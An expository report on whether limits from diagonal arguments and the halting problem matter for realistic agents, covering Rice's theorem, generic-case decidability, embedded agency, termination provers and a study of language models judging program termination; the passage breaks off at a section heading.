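# Whether the limits of self-reference bind realistic agents or only contrived cases

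## What a diagonal argument shows and what is in dispute

A diagonal argument refutes a supposed all-purpose predictor by constructing a case that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Georg Cantor used the technique in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets, and logicians used it in the 1930s to study the limits of calculation. Its most famous result is that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

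Everyone accepts the proof, but there is dispute about how much it matters outside textbooks. On the rarity view, the cases that defeat a predictor are curiosities that realistic systems can ignore or handle by approximation. On the routine view, other agents, published predictions and self-modification regularly produce such cases.

### The halting problem

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. Because programs are text, a program can take another program, or even itself, as input, just as a spell-checker can read its own source code. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever on that input.

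Running a program can show that it stops, but if it is still going after a week, we have learned little about whether it ever will. A computer can detect some endless runs, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the difficulty lies in the runs that neither stop nor repeat. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It never returns to an earlier state, since its numbers keep growing. It stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs forever if the conjecture is true, so anyone who could predict whether it stops could settle the conjecture.

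No program can solve the halting problem. To see why, suppose H is a perfect tester that takes any program p and any input x and always correctly returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not. We can then write a program q that takes a program p and calls H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops. Now suppose q is given its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops, so H is wrong either way. A perfect tester therefore cannot exist.

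The word "diagonal" comes from a table with programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. The entries below are invented, except for q's row, which follows from the others.

| | input p1 | input p2 | input p3 | input q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | stops | stops | loops | stops |
| p2 | loops | loops | stops | loops |
| p3 | stops | loops | stops | stops |
| q | loops | stops | loops | ? |

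Each entry in q's row is the opposite of an entry on the diagonal, so q behaves differently from every program above it in at least one place. In the bottom right corner q would have to behave differently from itself.

An even shorter version appeared in a letter to *The Computer Journal* by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. Alan Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten it. The program P in Strachey (1965) takes no input. It calls the tester on P itself, goes back to the start if the result is "True", and finishes if the result is "False". Either way, the tester has "exactly the wrong value". A contrary program is a program or agent that, like P, obtains a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. P can refer to itself because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can always obtain its own complete text and work with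 it.

Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the proof above, as Hamkins and Nenu show. Kleene gave the familiar self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the name in 1958. Turing's machines are meant to print the digits of a number forever, and he called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits. Suppose that some procedure could pick out the circle-free machines. Then a machine M could go down the list of them, work out the nth digit that the nth machine prints, and print it with 0 and 1 swapped. M would print infinitely many digits, so it would be on the list at some place k, and its kth digit would have to differ from itself. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists. From this Turing derived that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a question that Hamkins and Nenu regard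 as almost identical to the halting problem.

Turing preferred a variant in which M copies the digits instead of swapping them. When M reaches its own entry, it gets stuck, because to find its kth digit it must first find its kth digit. So self-prediction can fail through regress, even in a machine that isn't built to contradict the prediction.

### From halting to everything a program does

Halting is one of many undecidable questions about programs, meaning questions that no program answers correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that every question about what a program does is undecidable, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. For example, it is undecidable whether a program is a correct syntax checker for C++. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains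 the word "while", which is easy to check.

The proof shows that a procedure for recognising correct syntax checkers could also decide whether any program e stops on any input x, which no procedure can do for every e and x. For any e and x, we can write a new program that first runs e on x, discards the result, and then works as a correct syntax checker. If e stops on x, the new program is a correct syntax checker. If e does not stop, the new program never gets past its first step and checks nothing. The same argument applies if the new program sends an email or harms a human instead of checking syntax. This is the core of an argument that humans could not contain a superintelligent AI, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

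### Every tester fails somewhere, and no case defeats every tester

The theorems rule out a program that solves the halting problem perfectly, but they leave plenty of room for imperfect ones. This report calls such an imperfect program a tester, and a hard instance for a tester is a case on which it fails to give a correct "yes" or "no". One tester returns "I don't know" for everything, so it never errs but is useless. A far more careful one simulates the program it is given for an astronomically large number of steps and returns "yes" if the program stops, "no" if the machine's state repeats, and "I don't know" otherwise.

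Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, uses testers of this cautious kind to show exactly what Turing's result implies. By Turing's theorem, a tester T1 that never gives a wrong answer has a hard instance, I1. Since I1 in fact either stops or does not, there is a patched tester T2 that returns the right answer on I1 and otherwise runs T1. T2 has one fewer hard instance, but it is still a tester, so it has a hard instance I2, which was already hard for T1. Patching T2 gives T3, and so on without end. Every tester therefore has infinitely many hard instances, but no instance is hard for all testers.

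The Goldbach program shows how weak it is to claim that, for each program, some tester gives the right answer. One tester returns "yes" for it and another returns "no", so one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. Some tester is also right about every program of up to a million characters, because there are finitely many of them and a tester can look up the answers in a table. Knowing that this table exists doesn't tell us how to compile it.

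The order of the quantifiers matters because whoever chooses second can tailor their choice to the first. For any given tester, someone can build a program on which it fails, but for any given program, someone can also build a tester that handles it.

The failure is also local to the tester built into the program. If a contrary program is built around a tester that never errs but may return "I don't know", and the program stops when it receives that reply, then the tester would be wrong to return "yes" or "no". It therefore returns "I don't know", and the program stops. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that the program stops, although the tester itself cannot return that answer.

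### Consulting the predictor, and being hard anyway

People often conflate two obstacles by calling both "undecidability." One is prediction feedback, where a prediction influences the event it is about. The extreme case is the contrary program, which obtains the prediction and does the opposite. The other is intrinsic hardness, where a question is hard to decide even though nothing in it consults the predictor.

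Programs that are intrinsically hard to predict are easy to construct. For any program e, let Q simulate e step by step and stop if e stops. Q calls no tester and reacts to no forecast, but it stops exactly when e does, so a method that worked for every such Q would solve the halting problem. The Goldbach program is also free of feedback, and so is a program that searches for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation, another task for which no general method of prediction exists. The proofs of these results still rely on a contrary program, which is encoded in one of the simulated programs or equations. But no live predictor hands its output to the encoded program, and keeping the prediction secret would not make the equation any easier.

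When an event can respond to a prediction about it, keeping the prediction secret until the event is over can prevent that response. Secrecy does not stop the program in Turing's proof, which carries its own copy of the tester and can work out the prediction for itself. To do this, it needs the tester's text and enough computing power to finish the tester's calculation, so relative computing power matters as soon as resources are finite.

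Feedback can defeat a predictor even when the behavior being predicted is not computationally hard. A child who hears "you'll take the red sweet" and takes the green one has done so with almost no computation. But feedback doesn't always make forecasts false. A program that stops when the forecast is "stops" and loops when the forecast is "loops" makes either forecast true. Each forecast is then a fixed point, a prediction that stays correct after it has been announced and acted on. The contrary program has no fixed point, because it does the opposite of whatever is forecast.

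### Agents inside the world they model

Most of the worry about realistic systems concerns embedded agents, which are part of the world they model and so must model themselves. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the idea through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of parts similar to everything around her.

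The standard theory of ideal agents describes agents like Alexei, who are outside their environment. Its best-known model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, and it can consider all computable environments only because it is not part of any of them.

Demski and Garrabrant list self-reference among Emmy's obstacles because her map is part of the territory it describes, so changing the map changes the territory. They imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road under construction when the builders will see the map and choose a different route. No map can be accurate in that case, however good the surveyor. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance. Self-reference can also lead to a regress. If two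 agents each try to find out what the other will do by running the other's program, neither simulation ever finishes.

A further obstacle is size. A fully detailed model of the world would have to contain the agent in full detail, and as *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web version of the same material, puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This limits how much detail the model can hold. An agent can still hold its own complete source code, as Kleene's theorem guarantees, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might even know the true physics of its universe. But it lacks the capacity to work out the consequences.

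### The rarity view and the routine view

The case for the rarity view starts from the theorem's narrow scope. The theorem implies that every tester fails in some cases, but not that anyone will ever run into them. In 2011 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argued that most real programs that stop do so for rather simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. He pointed to Terminator, a tool that proves termination for many real programs and had found subtle errors in Microsoft software. He wrote that engineers work with confidence rather than guarantees and should get over their "unsolvability phobia". The same reasoning extends to self-prediction, since people plan their week with a crude picture of themselves and the plan mostly holds. If a perfect self-model is impossible, so are a perfect weather model and a perfect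 map of the coastline, and people don't treat those limits as foundational crises.

The routine view replies that contrary behaviour is simple. Strachey's program is two lines long. Contrary behaviour requires a prediction, access to it, and a reason to go against it, and competitors have all three whenever one of them would profit from surprising the other. Such cases don't have to arise by chance, because competitors look for them. Self-improving agents create more of them, since their predictions about themselves affect what they become. On this view, better approximation is also the wrong remedy. A more detailed survey doesn't help a mapmaker if the builders read the map and change what they build. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that embedded agents must solve several problems "different in kind" from the one that ideal reasoners solve.

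Neither side's favourite evidence tests the other's claim. The programs that Terminator handles come from people who want them to stop, and they don't call Terminator and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Its success is therefore evidence about intrinsic hardness among cooperative programs, but hardly any evidence about feedback. The road builders are contrary by assumption, so they show that an accurate map can be impossible, but not how often builders behave that way.

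Much of the disagreement is about which population to use when calling hard instances "rare". One option is all programs of a given length, nearly all of which nobody would ever write. Valmari finds that the share of hard instances among these depends on details of the programming language, but in many cases does not shrink to zero as programs get longer. Other options are the programs people do write, or the situations an agent meets, perhaps weighted by what is at stake. Weighting matters because a case that arises once in a million decisions is negligible in a spam filter but may matter more than all the others in a war.

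"Approximate" is just as ambiguous. An imperfect tester may return "I don't know", run forever without answering, or return a wrong answer, and these failures are not equivalent. Replacing every "I don't know" with "no" turns a cautious tester into one that errs, and nobody can reverse the change without knowing which answers were wrong. Abstaining is acceptable for a tool that checks software overnight, but it is less useful to an agent that has to act now, because doing nothing is also an action. Forecasts can also take the form of probabilities. This works in rock-paper-scissors: if each player expects the other to play every move with probability one third, and both do, neither gains by deviating. Whether a probability helps a predictor elsewhere depends on how the other party reacts to it.

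A programmer who wants their program to finish, a random draw, and a rival who has studied the predictor will select very different cases from the same possibilities. In Turing's proof, an opponent with a complete copy of the predictor and unlimited time chooses the case. Actual opponents have partial copies and deadlines, and much of the disagreement between the two views is about how much of the theorem still holds against such opponents.

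## How rare hard cases are among all possible programs

Every tester has infinitely many hard instances, so they can be rare only in the sense that they make up a small share of all programs. The usual measure of that share is asymptotic density. If the fraction of programs of size n that have some property approaches a limit as n grows, that limit is the property's asymptotic density. Among the whole numbers, for example, the even numbers have density one half and the perfect squares have density zero, although there are infinitely many of both.

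Mathematicians call a set of density one generic and a set of density zero negligible. A problem is generic-case decidable if some program solves it on a generic set of inputs. On the remaining inputs the program may run forever or return "I don't know", but it must never return a wrong answer. The idea comes from group theory, a branch of algebra in which most computational problems are undecidable. In the 1990s group theorists noticed that simple strategies still worked well on some of these problems, as Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007) recount in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*.

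The Post correspondence problem is one example. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are. No program solves this in every case. But the two texts can match only if one word in the first pair used is the beginning of the other, so a program can safely answer "no" whenever the list contains no such pair. Among random lists of twenty pairs of words of up to twenty letters, over a two-letter alphabet, fewer than one in 2,000 contains such a pair, and the share shrinks exponentially as the lists grow. An undecidable problem can therefore be easy on almost all inputs, for a trivial reason.

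### A typical machine falls off its tape

The halting problem is also generic-case decidable, at least for one common kind of Turing machine. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved this in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One*. Their machines have a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Each machine has n states, plus a halt state that ends the run. For each of the n states and each symbol under the head, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write, and whether to move left or right. The tape has a first cell and continues without end to the right. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the run ends, but this doesn't count as halting.

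The table has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry allows n + 1 next states, two symbols and two directions, which makes 4(n + 1) possibilities. This gives (4(n + 1))²ⁿ machines with n states, which is 64 for one state, 20,736 for two, and about 63 trillion for five.

Some of these machines are easy to judge without running them. If no entry in a machine's table leads to the halt state, the machine can't halt. Each of the 2n entries in such a table has 4n possibilities instead of 4(n + 1), so these machines make up a share of (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

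Hamkins and Miasnikov handle nearly all the others with a tester that runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape, or repeats a state. One of these must happen within n steps. The tester returns "yes" if the machine halts, "no" if it falls off the tape, and "I don't know" if it repeats a state. The tester is fast and never wrong, so they only need to show that "I don't know" answers become rare as n grows.

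The proof treats the machine's early steps as random, because a run that reaches a state for the first time uses a table entry it has not used before. Among all the machines that agree with the run so far, every next state is equally common. If there are a million states and the run has visited fifty, the chance that the next step returns to one of those fifty is one in 20,000. So for any fixed number of steps k, almost no machine repeats a state within k steps once the number of states n is large enough.

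The same reasoning applies to the direction of movement. Of the machines that agree with the run so far, exactly half move left next and half move right. So as long as the run keeps reaching new states, the head takes a random walk that starts at the edge, as if a coin decided each step. George Pólya's classical work on random walks implies that the head eventually falls off with probability one. It falls off at the first step in half of the machines, by the third step in five eighths, and by the hundredth in about 92%. We can therefore bring the share of machines that the tester settles as close to 100% as we like by choosing k large enough that the walk has almost certainly ended within k steps, and then n large enough that almost no machine repeats a state in that time.

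Hamkins and Miasnikov show that almost all of these machines fall off the tape before they halt or repeat a state. Halting machines therefore have density one if falling off counts as halting, and density zero if it doesn't. Other undecidable questions become easy for almost all machines for the same reason. For example, almost every machine computes a function defined for only finitely many inputs, because it looks at a few cells and then falls off the end.

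The share of machines for which the tester returns "I don't know" shrinks slowly as the number of states, n, grows. A run usually repeats a state after a number of steps comparable to the square root of n, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups, and in some runs the head stays on the tape that long. By a rough estimate that combines the two rates, the share is about a fifth for machines with 100 states, 8% with 10,000, and a little under 3% with a million.

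More importantly, the tester fails on every machine that executes a loop, because a loop returns to an earlier state. A machine that adds up a column of numbers of any length has to loop, since its instruction table is finite and the column can be longer than the table. The density-one set contains only machines whose runs end before they repeat a state, so it leaves out almost every program anyone would want to run.

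### Tapes without an edge

The proof fails for another common model, whose tape is infinite in both directions. The head still makes a random walk while the machine reaches new states, but the tape has no edge to fall off, and halting in that stretch is as unlikely as before. Almost every run therefore reaches a repeated state, which doesn't prove that the machine is in an endless loop, since the tape may have changed in the meantime. The tester can still decide the 13.5% of machines that have no transition to the halt state, because that argument doesn't involve the tape.

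Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether their theorem extends to two-way tapes and, if not, whether a tester could at least settle most cases. Gilman and colleagues did not know the answer to the first question in 2007, and *Generic case completeness* (2016) lists it as an open problem. It appears to still be open as of December 2026.

Alexander Rybalov gave a partial answer in 2007, proving that the share of hard instances cannot shrink exponentially fast, whichever kind of tape the machines use. The proof relies on unused states, as Valmari explains. If a machine with m states is given n − m more that it never enters, it behaves as before, whatever the table contains for the new states. Its copies therefore make up a share of 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵐ of all n-state machines, which goes to zero only as a power of n. If the original is a suitable contrary machine, built to defeat a particular tester, all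 its copies are hard for that tester.

The halting problem is thus harder in one respect than the Post correspondence problem, whose hard cases do become exponentially rare as inputs get longer. Other problems are harder still. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) show in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* that some natural problems remain undecidable on every generic set of inputs, and they construct problems that remain undecidable on every non-negligible set. We therefore can't infer how common a problem's hard cases are from its undecidability alone.

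A small change to the machines reverses the result of Hamkins and Miasnikov. Rybalov's *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (2017) considers machines whose early instructions may not refer to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this kind, so the restriction does not change what can be computed. Yet no tester decides halting on any generic set of these machines, whether the tape is one-way or two-way. The random-walk argument fails because it needs almost every step to lead to a fresh state, and the restriction prevents this.

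### "An anomaly stealing the result"

Valmari uses the phrase "an anomaly stealing the result" for theorems that hold for a reason unrelated to what we wanted to know. His clearest example is an invented programming language, SpaciousC++. It has the same syntax as C++, but a program runs normally only if the first half of its text is spaces. Otherwise it stops immediately.

SpaciousC++ is as powerful as C++, because any C++ program becomes a SpaciousC++ program if we put enough spaces in front of it. But almost no long program begins with that many spaces. A tester can therefore return "yes" when the spaces are missing and "I don't know" when they are present, and the share of programs that get "I don't know" approaches zero as programs get longer. This tester is almost perfect by the standard of asymptotic density, but it is worthless to a programmer because it returns "I don't know" for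 every program that somebody has written to do something.

Falling off the tape is an anomaly of the same kind, and so are errors in a program's text. Almost all strings of characters fail to compile as C++. If we count a program that doesn't compile as one that doesn't halt, then a compiler is already a tester that succeeds with density one. Hamkins and Miasnikov themselves warn that whether such strings count as programs, normally an unimportant formality, decides what happens "almost everywhere".

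Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that the share of hard cases depends on the numbering, the scheme that assigns each program a whole number as its index. By spreading the interesting programs thinly and filling the gaps with suitable others, she built one numbering in which every tester fails on almost all programs and another in which some tester succeeds on almost all. In a third, the share of hard cases never settles. As more programs are counted, some tester's success rate comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often, and every tester's comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

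*Universality and Almost Decidability* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) describes a language in which program number x stops immediately unless x is a perfect square, in which case it runs the program numbered √x in some ordinary language. Every ordinary program is still available, but only a thousand of the first million numbers run one, so halting is easy to decide for the other 99.9%. The paper also constructs universal languages, meaning languages that can express every program, in which almost all programs halt, yet no tester that must be right each time it answers can settle halting on a generic set, meaning a set that contains almost all programs.

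This also applies to problems other than halting. According to Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, any problem that is decidable on some infinite set of inputs that a program can list becomes generic-case decidable under a convenient encoding, one in which those easy inputs make up nearly all inputs. Astor therefore calls a set negligible only if it stays negligible under every computable reordering of the inputs. Under the resulting definitions, neither the halting problem nor any other non-trivial question about what programs do is decidable almost everywhere. This removes the best theorem for the rarity view, but it relies on a very demanding standard of rarity. The perfect squares don't count as negligible, for example, because a reordering can move them to the front.

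### When copies of every program stay common

Some programming languages have a property that keeps the share of hard instances from shrinking to zero as programs get longer. Valmari calls a language domain-frequent if each program has its own positive constant c such that, at every sufficiently large size n, at least a share c of all programs halt on exactly the same inputs as that program. A language whose compiler ignores everything after the end of a program has this property, since each program reappears with every possible string of junk attached.

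Valmari's Theorem 8 is about testing whether a program halts when given its own text as input. It shows that in a domain-frequent language, every tester fails on some positive share of programs at all sufficiently large sizes. The proof is a small variation on the usual one.

Let P be the program q from the previous section with any tester T in place of the perfect one. P loops if T returns "yes" about the program P receives, and stops if T returns "no". Now let P′ be any program that halts on exactly the same inputs as P, and suppose we run T on P′.

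Suppose T returns "yes", meaning that P′ halts on its own text. When P gets the text of P′ as input, it runs T, receives "yes" and loops. P′ halts on the same inputs as P, so P′ also loops on its own text, and "yes" is wrong. By the same reasoning, "no" would be wrong too. T can't answer correctly about P′, so P′ is a hard instance. By domain-frequency, programs that halt on the same inputs as P make up at least a share c of all programs from some size on, which completes the proof.

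If the tester returns "I don't know", we can make P either halt or loop. The hard instances built this way all halt if we make P halt, and all run forever if we make it loop. A tester that abstains therefore fails on a positive share of the programs that halt and a positive share of those that don't.

The common hard instances in this proof are all copies of one contrary program, mostly with different padding. Generic amplification, which Myasnikov and Rybalov use to construct problems that are undecidable on every generic set, also relies on multiplying equivalent inputs. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (Rybalov, 2024) generalises the method. Hard cases become common here because they have many duplicates, so their frequency is no better a guide to the difficulty of useful programs than the frequency of machines that fall off their tape.

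The guaranteed share can also be tiny. Valmari proves a similar theorem for C++ programs paired with an input file, leaving out programs with comments because comments would otherwise dominate the count. For a tester T, the guaranteed share of hard instances that halt is 256 to the power −(s + 1), where s is the size in bytes of a program that contains T. If s is 1,000, this is less than one in 10²⁴⁰⁰, though the true share may be much larger. For machines on one-way tapes, the share of hard instances goes to zero in the limit, but the tester still fails on about 8% of machines with 10,000 states. Whether the share vanishes in the limit therefore doesn't show how common hard instances are at realistic sizes.

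Each tester in Theorem 8 has its own constant, so the theorem leaves open whether better and better testers could push the share towards zero. In 2005 Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler answered this for testers that always return "yes" or "no" and are sometimes wrong. They considered whether a program halts on a given input, in a language where copies stay common. They showed that every tester's share of wrong answers exceeds the same positive constant at infinitely many sizes. But for any target above zero, some tester's share falls below the target at infinitely many sizes. The failure rate of a good tester therefore keeps rising and falling as size grows.

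That second tester has a built-in estimate of the share of programs that halt. For each size, it runs all programs of that size in parallel until that share has halted, then returns "yes" for those and "no" for the rest. A suitable estimate always exists, but there is no general method for finding it, so the tester has little practical use.

It is surprisingly hard to establish whether real programming languages are domain-frequent, and Valmari could not settle the question for C++. Adding one long piece of unused text in quotation marks to a program produces many copies of it, but these seem to become a vanishing share of all programs, because two such pieces allow asymptotically far more variants than one, and three allow more than two.

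### Empty input and self-input give opposite answers

How rare hard cases are can depend on which version of the halting problem we ask about, even in the same language. Valmari's Theorems 13 and 14 concern languages in which a program may be followed by dead text that the program cannot read.

Theorem 13 concerns whether a program halts on empty input. For any failure rate above zero, some tester fails no more often than that at every program size. As programs get longer, a growing share of them consist of a short working part followed by a long tail that doesn't affect the run. So a tester can look up the working part in a finite table of answers, and return "I don't know" if that part is too long for the table. A bigger table gives a lower failure rate. Like the table in the previous section, this one exists even if nobody can fill it in.

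Theorem 14 concerns whether a program halts when it receives its own text. Here there is a fixed positive share such that every tester fails on at least that share of programs at infinitely many sizes, and no table can avoid this. A program can't read its own dead tail directly, but it now receives a copy of the tail as part of its input, so two programs with the same working part and different tails no longer pose the same halting question.

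The proof uses this with a single program that works against every tester. The program uses the length of its input to choose from a list of all programs, so that each one is chosen at infinitely many lengths. It runs the chosen program as a tester on many copies of its own code that have the same length, then does the opposite of what the tester returns. Since one program works against all testers, the guaranteed share depends only on that program's size and no longer on the tester.

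Both versions of the halting problem are undecidable, and computability theory normally treats them as equivalent. Few people would have an opinion on which better represents ordinary software, but the share of failures can be made as small as we like in only one of them.

### Encodings that waste no space

The anomalies mostly depend on wasteful encodings. SpaciousC++ doubles the length of every program, and the trick with perfect squares has much the same effect. A natural way to exclude such encodings is to require that translating a program from any other language lengthens it by no more than a fixed number of characters. Lynch showed that, under a condition of this kind, there is a minimum positive share, the same for all testers, such that for every tester that never errs, at least that share of programs is hard at all sufficiently large sizes.

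*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) derives most such results from a weaker condition, that the programming language is optimal. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any given output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. The paper considers programs that take no input, and it allows a tester to fail by giving either a wrong answer or no answer.

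Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs side by side, wait until H of them had stopped, and conclude that the others never will. They would then know every text these programs can print, and could find one that none of them prints. So if H had a description much shorter than n bits, a program of fewer than n bits could use it to print that text, which is a contradiction. H must therefore take about n bits to describe.

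Suppose a tester rarely fails. We can wait until it has answered nearly all the questions, then count its "yes" answers to get a number close to H. We then need only a correction to get H exactly, and the smaller the failure rate, the shorter the correction. A failure rate of one in a thousand shortens the description of H by about ten bits, and one in a million shortens it by about twenty. Since H can't be compressed by more than a fixed amount, the failure rate can't go below a fixed level. This is true even if the tester can use random numbers.

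Every tester has a positive failure rate at all large sizes, and there is a common level that every tester's failure rate reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes. At other sizes, testers that sometimes give wrong answers can get below any chosen positive rate. Whether testers that fail only by answering "I don't know" can do the same depends on the language. They can in some optimal languages, but not in any language that has a program for translating every program from any other language into it while adding no more than a fixed number of bits.

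The program behind this argument runs the tester only to count its "yes" answers, and never does the opposite of what the tester returns. Unlike the proof of Theorem 8, the argument therefore doesn't get its hard instances by copying a contrary program, although the share it guarantees may again be tiny. The word "typical" also needs care because, according to the same work, the share of programs that halt in an optimal language keeps fluctuating as programs get longer and has no limit. There is therefore no overall percentage of programs that halt.

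### What "measure zero" can establish

The claim that hard cases have "measure zero" borrows a term from probability, where it describes events that can be ignored in any random draw. Astor notes that no random draw can make all whole numbers equally likely, and the same is true of programs. Asymptotic density can be used instead, but it depends on the order in which we list the programs.

With that caveat, the density-one theorems do support part of the rarity view. They show that a problem no program solves in every case is not necessarily hard in most cases. The halting problem for machines with a one-way tape and the Post correspondence problem are examples. Turing's theorem alone therefore doesn't show that software is unpredictable in general. The results about copies and optimal languages don't change this, because they need assumptions about the language that are not part of Turing's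 theorem.

The theorems can't show that hard cases are rare among the programs people encounter, because all the programs anyone will ever write form a finite collection, and any finite collection has density zero. A tester could succeed with density one and still fail on every program anyone writes, as the SpaciousC++ tester does. It could also fail on a positive share of all programs and succeed on every one that matters, if its failures are padded copies of a program nobody would write. Density is also no guide to cases chosen on purpose, since an opponent who wants a hard instance can pick one from the negligible set.

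If a tester settles a generic set of programs and we have to act on a program outside it, density doesn't help us guess whether that program halts because, as Calude and Desfontaines point out, the halting and the non-halting programs outside the set both have density zero.

The evidence that hard inputs are rare is more convincing for the simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating limited resources, than for the halting problem. Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which simplex takes exponentially long, but according to Gilman and colleagues, people use it hundreds of times a day and it almost always finishes quickly. A theorem also shows that it runs in linear time on a set of inputs of measure one, but much of the confidence in the method comes from its record on problems people needed to solve. The density theorems for halting provide no such record, and the inputs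 they average over are mostly machines that fall off their tapes, programs that stop at once, and copies of the same program with different padding.

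## Hard cases among programs that people actually meet

Programmers expect the loops they write to end, and they can usually give a reason. Vardi argued that most of these reasons are simple. If so, a tool that looks for simple reasons should settle whether most real programs halt. Researchers have now tested such tools, and language models, on thousands of real programs.

### How a termination prover works

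A termination prover is a program that tries to prove that another program stops on every input. Its main tool is the ranking function, a whole-number expression that is never negative when the loop starts another pass and drops by at least one on each pass. The value can't fall forever, so a loop with a ranking function must end.

For a loop that adds 3 to x while x is less than n, the prover can start from a template, f = a·x + b·n + c, and look for suitable values of a, b and c. Each pass changes f by 3a, so a must be −1/3 or lower for f to fall by at least one. f must also not be negative while x is less than n. The values a = −1, b = 1, c = 0 meet both conditions and give f = n − x. A constraint solver finds such values quickly, even though the loop has infinitely many possible inputs.

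The next loop is harder:

```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = any number the user types in
```

No template of the form a·x + b·y + c works, because the user can make y as large as they like. For the same reason, no formula in the starting values can bound the number of passes. But the prover can use the pair (x, y) and compare pairs in dictionary order, by x first and by y only if the x values are equal. The first branch lowers y and leaves x alone, and the second lowers x, so the pair goes down on every pass, whatever the user types. If we count a negative y as zero, the pair can't go down forever, so the loop always ends.

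To show that a loop can run forever, a prover looks for a set of states that the loop never leaves. If a loop subtracts 2 from x until x equals 0, the odd numbers are such a set, since an odd number minus 2 is odd and 0 is not.

When the prover runs out of templates or time, it returns "I don't know". Any loop that always ends and takes no input while it runs has a ranking function, namely the number of passes left, but the prover may not find one that can be written down and checked. The Collatz loop halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Every starting number anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021) translates loops of this kind into a form that termination provers accept.

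### Language models against the tools

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests provers on C programs every year. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. The models had to label each program "terminates" (on every input), "doesn't terminate" or "unknown". About two thirds of the programs do terminate. A model that answered "doesn't terminate" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that traces an endless run. A prover called UAutomizer then checked the witness.

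The competition's scoring penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points. A correct "doesn't terminate" earns 1 point if the witness passes the check and nothing if it fails. "Unknown" earns nothing. A wrong "doesn't terminate" loses 16 points. A wrong "terminates" loses 32, because engineers who trust it may release software that hangs. Answering "terminates" therefore scores better on average than "unknown" only if the model has at least a 94% chance of being right.

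The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model, drew ten at random, and accepted a verdict only if all ten agreed. With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the competition's winning tool, scored higher. Both models are from 2025, and neither had special training or prompting for the task.

Abstaining greatly improved the scores of weaker models. Qwen3-32B scored 225 with a single answer and 2,895 with the voting rule, which made it abstain on 23% of the programs. GPT-4o's score rose from −5,145 to 546. GPT-5 gave inconsistent answers on only 3% of the programs.

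When scored on a single answer, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an F1 score of 0.98 on the terminating programs. On the others, GPT-5 scored 0.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of the programs of that kind that it finds.

The models were much worse at backing up their verdicts. Only about 41% of their correct "doesn't terminate" verdicts came with a valid witness. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a run that the program can't make. The format may be part of the difficulty, because the models did better when asked for a formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the formula right 87% of the time and the graph 80% of the time. On 40 programs involving products and squares, it got the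 formula right 77% of the time.

A tool earns points for a correct "terminates" answer without having to prove it, and PROTON benefits from this too. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON detects endless runs soundly but relies on "high-confidence" checks for termination. The best performers are therefore testers that can be wrong, and they are less useful to someone who needs a guarantee than their scores suggest.

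All the models did worse on longer programs. GPT-5 made most of its errors on programs with several threads running at once, and almost none on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion. Much real software is long and has many threads, so GPT-5 would probably do worse on it than on these tasks.

### Who chooses the tasks

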